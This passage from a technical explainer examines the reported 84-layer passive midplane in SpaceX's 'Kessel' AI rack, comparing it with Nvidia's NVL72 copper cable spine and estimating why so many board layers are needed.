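# The 84-layer circuit board reported for SpaceX's Kessel rack

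## The November 2026 report and the parts of the rack

Kessel is the reported code name of an AI computer that SpaceX is developing for data centers on the ground and in orbit. It fills one rack, a tall cabinet of electronics, and is based on Nvidia's existing Vera Rubin NVL72. An NVL72 contains 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and copper cables at the back of the rack connect them into one machine. SpaceX would keep the GPUs but replace the cables with a single 84-layer circuit board. A high-end server motherboard has 15 to 20 layers, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026).

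The public information about Kessel goes back to one post on X by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries. An article by the Chinese technology site IThome on 凤凰网, *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026), dated the post to the morning of 11 November 2026 in China, still 10 November in the United States. Tom's Hardware covered it in English later on the 11th in *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. One of the more detailed accounts is in Chinese, 金融界's *只买芯片不买整机！SpaceX能如愿“去英伟达化”吗？* (2026). Together, these articles give the following specification, shown beside Nvidia's own rack.

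| | Kessel, as reported | Nvidia's NVL72 on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 Rubin | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 36 Vera | 36 Vera |
| Compute trays | 18 | 18 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 9 |
| Link between the trays | One passive circuit board, with trays back to back on its two sides | Cartridges of copper cable |
| Layers in that board | 84 | No such board |
| Board material | M10 laminate | No such board |
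| Place of use | Ground and orbit | Ground |

Most of the rack's contents stay as they are, but the board is new, and SpaceX reportedly wants to buy the chips directly from Nvidia and choose and source most of the other parts itself. SemiAnalysis called the design a "mini Kyber", after a larger rack on Nvidia's roadmap that also has a central board. The plan for Kyber's board was 156 layers of M9, a lower grade of material than M10. According to SemiAnalysis, using fewer layers makes the board easier to manufacture but requires a better material. The firm left open whether the smaller board makes the idea practical.

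The figure of 36 CPUs has weaker support than the rest of the table. Tom's Hardware gives it, but the accounts in 金融界 and by IThome on 凤凰网 list the GPUs and both kinds of tray without mentioning CPUs. An NVL72 normally has 36 CPUs, so a journalist could have taken the number from Nvidia's specification. The figure is probably right, but a company that designs its own compute boards could change the ratio of CPUs to GPUs.

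### How much weight the report can bear

The published accounts don't give the board's width, height or thickness, although thickness largely determines how hard it is to drill. They also don't name a manufacturer, report any electrical or mechanical tests, or give a date for a prototype or first installation. The only public information about the rack's status is that SpaceX "is developing" it, so an outsider can't tell whether an 84-layer board already exists or SpaceX has only a design for one.

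The number of articles doesn't make the layer count more certain, because they all rely on SemiAnalysis. ServerNews lists Tom's Hardware as its source, and Tom's Hardware credits SemiAnalysis. A longer piece by the Chinese financial news service Cailian, *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026), published on 凤凰网, also attributes its facts to SemiAnalysis. None of these outlets describes a second source, such as a supplier who has seen the board.

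A good deal therefore depends on SemiAnalysis, which is well placed to hear about such a design. The firm sells a parts and power model of the Vera Rubin NVL72, whose listed contents include the NVLink cabling, the connectors and the laminates in the main boards. It also follows SpaceX closely. A week before the Kessel post, its article *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported that SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction, and that the firm had identified more than 9 of the roughly 13 gigawatts SpaceX was aiming for in 2027. Its analysts plausibly talk to the companies that would quote for an 84-layer board. The firm also sells early information to subscribers, which gives it an incentive to publish first.

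It is too early to judge SemiAnalysis's earlier report on this kind of hardware. In July 2026 the firm reported that manufacturing trouble with the central board of Nvidia's Kyber rack had delayed the rack by more than twelve months, into 2028. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (2026), "Our roadmap is intact," but would not elaborate, so it was unclear whether the company meant its original roadmap or a revised one. On 1 December, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) still listed Kyber as due in the second half of 2027.

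SpaceX and Nvidia have neither confirmed nor denied the name Kessel in any of this coverage, but they have announced a related project. In August 2026, months before the SemiAnalysis post, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* reported that an adapted NVL72 would fly on SpaceX's Starmind satellite. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced such a system, which it designed with SpaceX, under the name Kyber Galaxy. SemiAnalysis is therefore the only source for the 84 layers, the M10 laminate and the name Kessel, but not for the claim that SpaceX wants 72 Rubin GPUs in orbit.

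### GPUs, trays and NVLink

A GPU package is the finished component that an assembler fixes to a circuit board. It contains one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon, together with stacks of memory on a shared base. A Rubin package has two dies with 336 billion transistors between them and 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

The word "package" matters because the industry counts GPUs either by package or by die. An earlier SemiAnalysis article listed the Vera Rubin rack as the "NVL144", although it held 72 packages, because 144 was the number of dies. The two ways of counting probably also explain why, in the Kessel coverage, IThome gives Kyber 144 GPUs and Cailian gives it 576. The second number is exactly four times the first, as one would expect if IThome counted packages and Cailian counted dies, with four dies to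 a package. The accounts agree that Kessel has 72 packages and twice as many dies.

The packages sit in trays, flat metal drawers that a technician can slide out of the rack. The 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs are divided among 18 compute trays, so each tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs. The CPUs are general-purpose processors that run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. The nine switch trays contain switch chips, which pass data between the GPUs in the compute trays.

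NVLink is Nvidia's name for the electrical connection that carries this traffic. Without switches, 72 GPUs would need a direct link for every pair, or 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 links. With switches, each GPU connects only to the switch chips, and a message can travel between any two GPUs through one switch. Cables connect the two kinds of tray in an NVL72, and the board would have to make those connections in Kessel.

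The rack joins 72 GPUs mainly because large AI models do not fit in one. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. Four Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could barely store it and would have little room left for intermediate results. All 72 together have about 20.7 terabytes, the figure Voltgrid News quotes from Nvidia's datasheet for the whole rack.

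When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU needs results from the others. In one common arrangement, each GPU multiplies its own slice of a large table of numbers, and the GPUs must combine their partial results before any of them can start the next stage. A model goes through many such stages for every word or word fragment it produces, and if the exchange is slow, the GPUs sit idle at each one. The 72 GPUs "work as one machine" in the sense that a fast enough link lets software treat them almost as one very large GPU.

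Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain. A tutorial on AI racks at Hot Chips (2025), a conference on processor design, distinguished it from the scale-out network, which connects all the accelerators in a cluster over Ethernet or InfiniBand, two standard kinds of data center network. A typical large installation uses NVLink inside the rack and a scale-out network between racks. The tutorial recommended passive copper links where possible and optical links where necessary. Passive copper links are simple and draw no power of their own, but very fast signals fade over a short distance in copper. This is a strong reason to put all 72 GPUs in a single cabinet, close to their switches.

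### What a circuit board is

A printed circuit board is a rigid sheet of insulating material that carries flat copper wires called traces. The simplest boards have traces on one or both faces. For a more complicated board, the factory etches a separate pattern into each of many thin copper sheets, stacks them with insulation in between, and presses the stack into one slab. Each copper sheet is a layer. In an 84-layer board, some layers are usually continuous sheets of copper that carry no signals and shield the signals on neighboring layers.

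Circuit boards have multiple layers because traces on the same layer cannot cross without touching. When two routes conflict, the designer moves one to another layer. The factory connects the layers with a via, a drilled hole plated inside with copper. In a board with connectors on its surface, a signal typically enters at a connector, goes down a via to an inner layer, runs along a trace, and leaves through a second via.

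At NVLink speeds, a single trace per signal is too vulnerable to interference, so each signal travels on two conductors side by side, called a differential pair. The transmitter drives the two in opposite directions, and the receiver measures only the difference between them. If one conductor is at +0.2 volts and the other is at −0.2 volts, the difference is 0.4 volts. If nearby electronics add 0.05 volts to both, they become +0.25 and −0.15, and the difference is still 0.4. Differential pairs take up more space on the board because every signal needs two traces, and two vias at each change of layer.

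The insulation matters nearly as much as the copper. Board factories buy it as laminate, typically a glass fabric in hardened resin, with copper foil bonded to its faces, which the factory then etches. A fast signal loses some energy in the insulation as well as in the metal. The labels M9 and M10 grade laminates by this loss, and the higher number means less of it. SEMIVISION, a semiconductor newsletter, describes 52-layer boards made with M9, already a premium grade, in Nvidia's plans for another rack, the LPX, which is for running trained models. Kessel's board would have more layers and a higher-grade laminate.

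Tom's Hardware wrote that Kessel has a "solid-state interconnect architecture", and Cailian's article on 凤凰网 repeated the expression in Chinese, in the same passage that calls the board passive. The phrase is misleading because "solid-state" normally refers to semiconductor electronics, as in a solid-state drive, so a reader could picture a board full of chips that amplify or redirect the signals. A passive board has copper, insulation and connectors in the signal's path, and no transistors. The switching happens in the nine switch trays, as it does in Nvidia's rack. The phrase may only have meant that the connection is rigid and has no loose cables, which would be true. But a passive board cannot restore the strength that a signal loses in the copper and laminate on its way to the tray on the other side.

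## What the copper cable spine does in an NVL72

Kessel's board would replace the NVL72's NVLink spine, which stands upright behind the trays and which SemiAnalysis usually calls the copper backplane. The spine consists of four tall cartridges that together hold more than 5,000 copper cables in the rack design NVIDIA (2024) published for Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four cartridges for the newer rack too. The cables carry only NVLink traffic. Power comes from a metal bar, coolant comes through pipes, and the network links to other racks leave from the front of the trays.

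### From one GPU to another

When a GPU sends a partial result to a GPU in another tray, the signal first crosses a short stretch of circuit board to a connector at the back of its tray. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) traces this path for Blackwell, where each GPU has its own connector with contacts for 72 differential pairs. The connector plugs into a matching one on a cartridge. Inside the cartridge, the signal runs up or down a cable to the height of a switch tray, then passes through a second pair of mated connectors to a switch chip. The chip retransmits the data through another cable and two more pairs of connectors to the GPU that needs it.

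A switch chip retransmits the data at full strength, so losses don't build up over the whole route. A replacement board only has to deliver a readable signal between a GPU and a switch chip, in either direction.

Nvidia has already replaced cable with circuit board in part of this route. In Blackwell's switch trays, short internal cables run from the rear connectors to the chips. Patel and colleagues explained that 576 pairs on such a small board would interfere with one another too much and lose more signal than in cable. Rubin's switch trays have no internal cables for NVLink. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) reported in *Vera Rubin* that the signals now run through a 32-layer board made from laminate of grade M8 or better. Nvidia can evidently route several hundred NVLink pairs through one board at Rubin's speed, but this only partly supports Kessel's design because the distance inside a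 tray is much shorter than the height of the spine.

### Why every GPU connects to every switch chip

The Rubin rack has 36 switch chips, four in each of the nine switch trays. Every GPU has a link to every switch chip, which makes 72 × 36 = 2,592 links. The switch chips have no links to each other, but because each one is linked to all 72 GPUs, data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch chip, which network engineers call one hop.

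A single switch chip could also deliver data in one hop, but it would need 36 times the capacity of Nvidia's. Each Rubin GPU can send 14.4 terabits (1.8 terabytes) per second, so all 72 can send about 1,037 terabits per second. Chu and colleagues put the capacity of one Nvidia switch chip at 28.8 terabits per second, or 1/36 of that total. A GPU therefore splits a large message across its 36 links, and each chip forwards one part.

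Direct connections between all the GPUs would take slightly fewer links, but they would be much slower. Each GPU would have to divide its 1.8 terabytes per second among 71 others, or about 25 gigabytes per second each. If it had data for only one of them, the other 70 links would sit idle. The switches let it send the full 1.8 terabytes per second to any single GPU. Patel and colleagues similarly criticized AMD's and Intel's 2024 systems, which had lower bandwidth between processors because they had no switches.

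For Blackwell, Nvidia also offered a version that spread the 72 GPUs over two neighboring racks, for data centers that couldn't power or cool a full one. It needed 36 switch chips instead of the single rack's 18, 162 additional expensive cables between the racks, and about 10 kilowatts more power. Data crossing between racks took two hops. Patel and colleagues judged that the added delay would go unnoticed in training and matter only slightly when a model answers users. The extra chips, cables and power were a bigger drawback than the delay.

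### How Rubin doubles the bandwidth without more cables

The cable count follows from Blackwell's bandwidth. Each Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) per second and receive the same amount. One differential pair carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, so each GPU needs 36 pairs to send and 36 to receive, 72 in all. A rack has 72 GPUs and each cable contains one pair, so the rack needs 72 × 72 = 5,184 cables, the figure Patel and colleagues gave.

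Rubin keeps the same number of cables. Doubling the bandwidth by Blackwell's method would have taken more than 10,000, and Chu and colleagues wrote that the existing 5,000 had already caused reliability problems in large installations. They also considered a wider rack, like AMD's Helios, but its signals would have to travel farther across the circuit boards. Nvidia instead made each of the 72 pairs from a GPU carry 200 gigabits per second in both directions at once.

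Two signals traveling in opposite directions on the same pair of wires add together, so each end receives the other's signal mixed with the much stronger one its own chip is transmitting. A circuit called a hybrid subtracts a copy of the chip's own signal, leaving the incoming one.

The subtraction has to be accurate. Suppose the chip transmits at 0.4 volts and the incoming signal has faded to 0.04 volts. The receiver sees 0.44 volts, subtracts a 0.4-volt copy of the outgoing signal and recovers 0.04. If the copy is 5 percent too small, at 0.38 volts, the result is 0.06, an error half as large as the incoming signal. Timing errors do similar damage, and Chu and colleagues warned that even a slight delay in the copy can make a link fail. Nvidia uses the technique over at least a meter of copper, whereas chip designers had previously used it over less than 5 millimeters, between dies in one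 package.

The more the incoming signal fades, the more exact the subtraction must be. If Kessel's board loses more signal than cable does, it would leave less room for error in a link that already has little.

The table compares the two generations. The pairs per link and per chip follow from the other figures.

| | Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU, both directions together | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
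| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Switch chips | 18 | 36 |
| Pairs from each GPU | 72 | 72 |
| Pairs from each GPU to each switch chip | 4 | 2 |
| Pairs at each switch chip | 288 | 144 |
| Cable cartridges | 4 | 4 |
| Cables | 5,184 | 5,184 |

Rubin's bandwidth figures date from its launch and appear in Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture*. Nvidia's datasheet repeats the 260 terabytes per second. In November 2026, however, ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reported that Nvidia's final specification lowers the NVLink bandwidth, and Schilling (2026), in *Für Vera Rubin*, also reported a cut. Nvidia could do this by running each pair a little slower, without changing the topology or the cable count.

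The compute side has 72 connectors, one for each GPU, but published counts for the switch side differ. Patel and colleagues described four connectors per tray with 144 pairs each. Chu and colleagues later gave 72 pairs per connector and wrote that this had not changed since Blackwell, which implies eight connectors per tray. Both versions give 576 pairs per tray and 5,184 for the rack. They may differ only over whether two side-by-side blocks of contacts count as one connector.

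If Nvidia divides the cables evenly, each cartridge has 1,296. That would fit a layout in which each cartridge serves one of the four GPUs in every compute tray, since 18 trays with 72 pairs per GPU also gives 1,296.

### Why Nvidia chose copper over optics

Nvidia could have sent the data through optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical and optical signals. Distance within a rack would then hardly matter. Patel and colleagues calculated what this would require in a Blackwell rack. The 72 GPUs together send 518 terabits per second, which takes 324 transceivers of 1.6 terabits per second each, and the switches need another 324. At about 30 watts each, the 648 transceivers would use 19.4 kilowatts, close to Nvidia's own estimate of 20. The rest of the rack draws about 124 kilowatts.

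At $850 each, the transceivers would also have cost Nvidia $550,800 per rack. With Nvidia's 75 percent gross margin, a customer would have paid about $2.2 million for them. Patel and colleagues added that such new transceivers fail far more often than copper cables. An earlier Nvidia system, designed to connect 256 GPUs by NVLink, never shipped, which they blamed on transceiver costs.

Rubin's doubled bandwidth would require 1,296 of the same transceivers, which would draw almost 39 kilowatts, about a fifth of the 180 to 220 kilowatts that Chu and colleagues gave for the rack. Newer optics would reduce copper's power advantage. Chu and colleagues estimated that putting the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip cuts the power for optical links between racks by about 70 percent. The same saving inside the rack would bring the 39 kilowatts down to about 12, compared with none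 for copper cable without amplifiers.

Copper limits the size of the machine. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, displayed the spine at the Computex trade show in May 2025 and said, "This is as far as any SerDes is ever driven." A SerDes is the circuit that puts data onto a wire and reads it at the other end. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Computex 2025 Keynote Live Coverage* (2025), Nvidia put everything in one liquid-cooled rack because of that limit.

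Putting the switch trays in the middle of the rack also keeps the cables short. A slide by an Nvidia engineer, Norton (2025), in *Case Study*, shows nine switch trays with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. The trays are 44.45 millimeters apart, so the vertical distance between a compute tray and a switch tray averages about 40 centimeters and is at most 80. With all the switch trays at one end, the average would be about 60 centimeters and the maximum about 116. Norton also credited the narrow tray spacing with better NVLink signals. This spacing saves about 12 centimeters over the 27 trays compared with another common rack format.

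### Why Nvidia chose cable over a board

The main reason to use cable is that a fast signal fades less in it than in a circuit board trace of the same length. Cable also keeps the signal pairs apart, whereas on a board thousands of traces must share the space between the same rows of connectors.

Cable also has manufacturing advantages. A factory can test each cable before it goes into a cartridge, and each cartridge before it goes into a rack. A bad cable costs little to throw away. A board with 5,184 pairs is a single part, so a serious defect in any pair can ruin the whole board if the factory can't repair it.

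Cable is probably cheaper than many people assumed. Some investors estimated in 2024 that a Blackwell rack contained $216,000 of NVLink cabling, or $3,000 per GPU. They seem to have started from the retail price of a finished network cable, and Patel and colleagues called the result far too high. They attributed most of the real cost to the connectors and to attaching the cables to them. Replacing the cables with a board would save SpaceX the work of attaching more than 10,000 cable ends, but the savings would be limited because the board needs connectors on both faces to receive the trays.

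NVIDIA referred to "active copper cables" in the spine, a term that normally means cables with amplifier chips in their plugs, but it was probably using "active" loosely. In the detailed path traced by Patel and colleagues, the spine has only connectors and wire. They counted active cables separately, for the links between racks in the two-rack version. The distinction matters because if the spine had amplifier chips, a passive board would have to work without them.

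Inside the compute trays, Nvidia has moved from cables to a circuit board. Blackwell's trays contained delicate cables that workers easily scratched or damaged during assembly. In Rubin's trays, modules plug into a small midplane, and Huang said in January 2026 that assembly time had fallen from two hours to five minutes. Chu and colleagues judged that the savings in labor and spoiled trays more than covered the cost of better board material. SpaceX reportedly wants to make the same trade for the whole rack, but it is easier within a tray, where the midplane's signals run at 64 gigabits per second in each direction, about a third of NVLink's rate, and cover around half a meter of board.

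### Length, mass and space

The cables in a Blackwell spine total about two miles, or 3.2 kilometers, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia CEO Unveils AI Supercomputer Breakthroughs at Computex 2025* (2025). That averages 62 centimeters for each of the 5,184 cables. This length fits the rack's geometry, since the average vertical run is 40 centimeters and bends and sideways travel add about 20.

Introl's *NVIDIA's Computex 2025 Revolution* describes the cables as "precisely length-matched". This probably refers to the two conductors within each pair, since the cables can hardly all be equally long when their average length is shorter than the longest vertical run. If one conductor is longer than the other, the two halves of the signal arrive at different times and the receiver measures a blurred difference.

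The spine weighs 70 pounds (32 kilograms), according to ServeTheHome. TMTPost reported that the complete rack weighs 1.8 tons, so the spine makes up a little under 2 percent of it. Both figures are for Blackwell, but Rubin's spine has the same number of cables and connectors and should weigh about the same. Removing the spine from a rack that flies to orbit could save at most 32 kilograms, minus the mass of the new board.

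The structure around the spine weighs more than the spine itself. NVIDIA added over 100 pounds of steel to the Blackwell rack, partly because pushing all the connectors together produces 6,000 pounds of force, an average of about 220 pounds for each of the 27 trays. The force comes from the contacts gripping each other, so a board with the same connectors would produce it too and need its own support against bending.

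The spine also makes the rack deeper. NVIDIA extended the frame at the rear to protect the cable supports and coolant fittings. Norton's drawing shows a 132-millimeter extension on a rack 1,068 millimeters deep, for a total of 1,200 millimeters, the same depth GIGABYTE lists for its Rubin rack. The coolant pipes need part of that space, so removing the cables alone would not recover all of it.

### Faults in the spine

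Each cable has two conductors and two ends, so manufacturers have to attach more than 20,000 conductor ends correctly in each spine. Even a very low fault rate affects many racks. If each cable independently had a one in 10,000 chance of failing within a year, about 40 percent of racks would have at least one failure. With twice as many cables, the share would be about 65 percent. The real failure rate could be quite different, but the calculation shows why Nvidia was reluctant to double the number of cables.

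Installing the trays can also cause damage. The connectors are at the back, where a technician can't see them, and must line up as the tray slides in, which is called blind mating. The tray connects to the power bar, the NVLink connectors and the coolant pipes at once, as ServeTheHome's *This is the NVIDIA MGX 44RU Manifold for Liquid Cooling* describes. Nvidia added guide rails and latches to align everything, and gave the coolant fittings some room to move. If a connector still goes in at an angle, it can bend a contact and disable a pair. Bent contacts are a plausible cause of NVLink faults, but it isn't clear how often they occur in these racks. A board with the same kind of connector would have the same weakness.

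When a link fails, the cause can be hard to find. A link between a GPU and a switch chip passes through two trays, two mated pairs of connectors and a cable, and a fault in any of them can produce similar errors. A technician can swap the trays fairly easily, but if the errors continue, the fault is probably in the cartridge, which sits behind everything else.

In August 2025, well over a year after Nvidia announced the Blackwell rack, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that its spine, the copper backplane, was "still not that reliable" even after extensive burn-in, a period of heavy use meant to expose weak parts before delivery. Operators complained to them that Nvidia's tools for diagnosing backplane errors were inadequate. Nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks, which Patel and Nishball blamed on immature software as well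 as reliability problems. They urged Nvidia to require stricter tests from the companies that assemble the racks. SemiAnalysis keeps its detailed reliability analysis for subscribers, so the open evidence is the judgment of well-connected analysts rather than a failure rate.

Nvidia has since worked on both the faults and ways to find them. Converge Digest reported that Rubin's NVLink switches support continuous health monitoring and can isolate faults in the links. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published tests on a pre-production Rubin rack built by Dell. It spread a language model across many GPUs, so the work depended heavily on the spine. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, took the results as proof that the backplane was working well, although they had not verified the measurements. A benchmark on one rack is weak evidence of how many cables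 will fail over several years. Ibarra and colleagues still expected Rubin production to grow much faster than Blackwell's had, partly because the compute trays no longer contain cables and partly because Nvidia had put so much work into fixing the Blackwell spine.

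## How a midplane replaces the cables, and why it needs so many layers

A midplane is a circuit board mounted across the inside of a chassis, with connectors on both faces so removable units can plug in from the front and back. ServerNews reports that Kessel's compute trays and switch trays sit "back to back" around such a board. The 18 compute trays would plug into one face and the nine switch trays into the other, so each NVLink pair would enter through one face and leave through the other.

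ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* points out that blade servers, which pack many thin computers into one chassis, have used midplanes for years. Those boards usually needed large cutouts so that cooling air could pass from front to back, which left less room for connectors and traces. A rack with liquid cooling throughout doesn't need the cutouts, so the designer can cover nearly the whole board with connectors.

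### Backplanes and boards that plug straight together

A backplane has units on only one face. The cable spine of an NVL72 serves as a backplane because all 27 trays plug into it from the same side, which is why SemiAnalysis calls it one even though it is made of cable. Engineers and journalists use "backplane" and "midplane" loosely. The ServeTheHome article has "midplane" in its title but calls the same board a "backplane" in its closing paragraph.

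SpaceX could in principle have replaced the spine with a backplane and left all 27 trays in one stack. At the ground rack's tray spacing of 44.45 millimeters, that board would be about 1.2 meters tall. With the switch trays moved to the other face, the board only has to be as tall as the 18 compute trays, or 0.8 meters.

A rack can also do without a board in the middle. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood explains in notes on Nvidia's racks that Cray EX, a supercomputer design, mounts its compute blades at a right angle to its switch blades. If one stack of cards lies flat and another stands on edge behind it, every card in the first stack meets every card in the second at one point, where a connector can join them directly.

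For Kessel's trays, this arrangement would give 18 × 9 = 162 meeting points. The 5,184 pairs divide evenly among them, so each would need 32. No signal would have to travel up, down or sideways between trays, so SpaceX wouldn't need an 84-layer board. But the trays would have to change a good deal. Each compute tray would need nine connectors along its rear edge, and each GPU would have to send eight of its 72 pairs to each connector. Each switch tray would have to be 80 centimeters tall to reach all 18 compute trays.

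The published accounts don't describe how Kessel's trays are oriented. The layer count strongly suggests that they are parallel, because a right-angle layout would need almost no routing in the board. Nvidia's larger Kyber rack, to which SemiAnalysis compared Kessel, has a parallel layout. Its compute blades stand upright "like books on a shelf" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and Lockwood observed that the switch blades behind them do too. He concluded that the board between them must contain some sophisticated routing.

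### The other midplane, inside each compute tray

The small midplane inside each Vera Rubin compute tray is a different board. It connects the tray's two main boards, called Strata, which hold the GPUs and CPUs, to the modules at the front, such as the network cards. It does not connect the trays to each other. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*, the sales page for its model of the rack's parts, lists "the compute tray and midplane" in a separate group from "the NVLink backplane and cabling".

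This causes some confusion about whether the rack has cables. Particle.news' *Nvidia Opens Vera Rubin AI Rack Design* correctly describes the compute tray as having a circuit-board midplane "that replaces cables", but a reader could easily take this to mean the whole rack. The online explainer *Predict before you read* describes the 72 GPUs as communicating "across a copper midplane spine", which merges the small boards in the trays with the cable cartridges behind them. The connectors also have similar names. SemiAnalysis lists two types from the Paladin HD2 family, one for joining boards and one for NVLink.

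"Cableless" here means that the tray has no data cables. Short power cables still run from the rear of the tray to the Strata boards, and one feed passes under the midplane to the front modules.

The word "midplane" has a different scope in both Kyber and Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia's orbital system, where it refers to a board that joins GPU units to switch units and so replaces the spine. SiliconANGLE calls Kyber's board a "cableless midplane", and NVIDIA (2026) calls Kyber Galaxy's a "cableless NVLink midplane". Kessel's board is the same kind, since connecting a few network cards would not need 84 layers.

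### What moving the switch trays changes

Compute trays and switch trays can sit closer together when they no longer share one stack. In the ground rack, the vertical distance between a compute tray and a switch tray averages about 40 centimeters and reaches 80. If Kessel kept the same tray spacing and SpaceX spread the nine switch trays evenly over the height of the 18 compute trays, the average would fall to about 27 centimeters and the maximum to 73. If the switch trays were packed together at mid-height, the average would be about 22 centimeters and the maximum about 56. A trace may also have to run sideways, by a distance that depends on where the connectors are.

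The shorter paths partly make up for a circuit board's higher loss. A tidier cable layout could not shorten the paths as much, because in a single stack the switch trays take up 40 centimeters of height that many signals have to cross.

Putting the switch trays behind the compute trays makes the tray stack a third shorter, with 18 slots instead of 27, but also deeper. If a compute tray has depth D and a switch tray has depth d, then at the same width the old stack's volume is proportional to 27 × D and the new one's to 18 × (D + d), ignoring the spine and the board. These are equal when d is half of D. The back-to-back rack is therefore smaller only if the switch trays are less than half as deep as the compute trays, or if removing the cables frees a lot of space.

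Nine switch trays of normal height would fill only half of the 18 slots behind the board. SpaceX could make the switch trays twice as tall and shallower, or use the free slots for power equipment. Nvidia wants Kyber Galaxy to take up a third of the ground rack's volume. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that Kyber Galaxy also arranges 18 compute and nine switch units around a midplane. Moving the switch trays can't save that much space, so most of the reduction would have to come from shrinking the trays and leaving out parts that a rack needs only on the ground.

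The size of Kessel's board is unknown, as are the depth and spacing of its trays and the type of connector. The 80 centimeters above is based on the ground rack's spacing, which SpaceX has little reason to keep in a satellite.

### Why the traces can't share a few layers

Traces on the same layer can't cross, so the wiring problem resembles an old puzzle in which each of three houses must be connected to the water, gas and electricity works without any lines crossing. The puzzle has no solution on a flat sheet of paper, and an NVL72 has 72 GPUs in place of the three houses and 36 switch chips in place of the three works.

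The connectors make the problem much worse. Each connector contact continues into the board as a via. The 5,184 pairs have two conductors each and need a via at both ends, which makes 20,736 signal holes, plus more for the ground contacts that shield them. A hole drilled through the whole board takes up the same spot on every layer, including layers its signal doesn't use. Under a connector, a trace can only run through the narrow gaps between rows of holes.

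Not all 84 layers can carry signals, because some have to be ground layers, continuous copper sheets that shield the signals and carry their return current. Signal and ground layers usually alternate, so each signal layer has ground above and below. If the two outer surfaces hold only connector pads and ground, 82 layers remain, and probably about half of them, or roughly 40, carry signals.

If 40 of the layers carry signals and each pair stays on one layer for its whole length, each signal layer carries about 130 of the 5,184 pairs. This is an estimate, because SemiAnalysis reported only the total number of layers.

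A designer can't judge from an average of 130 alone whether the pairs fit, because they don't all run side by side. Some are short and others cross most of the board. The board is most crowded in the middle. If the trays on both faces are arranged symmetrically, half of each compute tray's switch connections lie on the other side of the midline. About 2,592 pairs then have to cross that line, or 65 on each of 40 signal layers.

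### A check on the 84 layers

The connectors limit how many pairs can cross the midplane, and the best public guide to their shape is the Kyber prototype that Nvidia showed in 2025. Lockwood counted its contacts from his own photographs. One compute-facing side had 72 connector housings, four for each of 18 blades, and each housing appeared to have 19 rows of four pairs. That makes 76 pairs per housing, slightly more than the 72 pairs a Rubin GPU uses. One housing of about this size per GPU would suit Kessel, although SpaceX may have chosen something else.

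A tray is thin, so the long side of each housing has to lie along the tray's edge. A trace running from one tray to another passes the housings in between through the gaps between their rows. Each housing has 19 rows and therefore 18 gaps, so four housings side by side have 72. If one pair fits in each gap, a layer can carry 72 pairs across the midline, and 2,592 pairs need 36 signal layers. Alternating these with 37 ground layers brings the total to 73. The other 11 of the reported 84 layers could be used for power, the outer surfaces, or routes that don't fit the ideal pattern.

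The assumptions are rough, so the result's closeness to 84 is partly luck. If two pairs fit in each gap, 18 signal layers are enough and the total falls to 37. If the holes for the switch connectors, which are drilled from the other face, block a third of the gaps, the board needs 54 signal layers and 109 layers in all. Space between the housings would provide extra routes and lower the number. Still, 84 is well inside the range that this simple count from the known number of pairs gives, so the reported figure is at least plausible for this job, whereas 20 or 300 layers would not have been.

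The next table varies the use of the layers while keeping the total at 84. The last column compares with the 72 gaps.

| Assumption | Signal layers | Pairs per signal layer | Pairs side by side at the midline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and ground layers alternate | 40 | 130 | 65 |
| The same, with ten layers set aside for power | 36 | 144 | 72 |
| The same as the first row, with 10 percent spare pairs | 40 | 143 | 71 |
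| Two ground layers for every signal layer | 27 | 192 | 96 |
| Two signal layers between each pair of ground layers | 54 | 96 | 48 |
| Alternating, but with separate pairs for sending and receiving | 40 | 259 | 130 |

The two-grounds case shields the signals best, but 96 pairs wouldn't fit through 72 gaps unless some gaps took two pairs or some traces went around the housings. Putting two signal layers between grounds leaves plenty of room, but pairs on the two neighboring layers have no copper between them and can interfere. Rubin's links are poorly suited to tolerate that interference because each receiver must already subtract its own chip's signal very accurately.

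As the last row shows, Kessel's board would need 10,368 pairs without Rubin's two-way signaling, and 130 of them would have to cross the midline on each layer. By the same one-pair-per-gap count, such a board would need 72 signal layers and about 145 layers in all. Nvidia adopted two-way signaling for the cable spine, but it also makes a board without cables far more practical.

A larger board could need fewer layers, since wider gaps between the housings leave more room for traces, but the traces would be longer and the board would have more mass. A compact board for a satellite favors short traces and many layers. This tradeoff may be why different designers could choose quite different layer counts for the same 72 GPUs.

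### What "passive" means, and what else the board could carry

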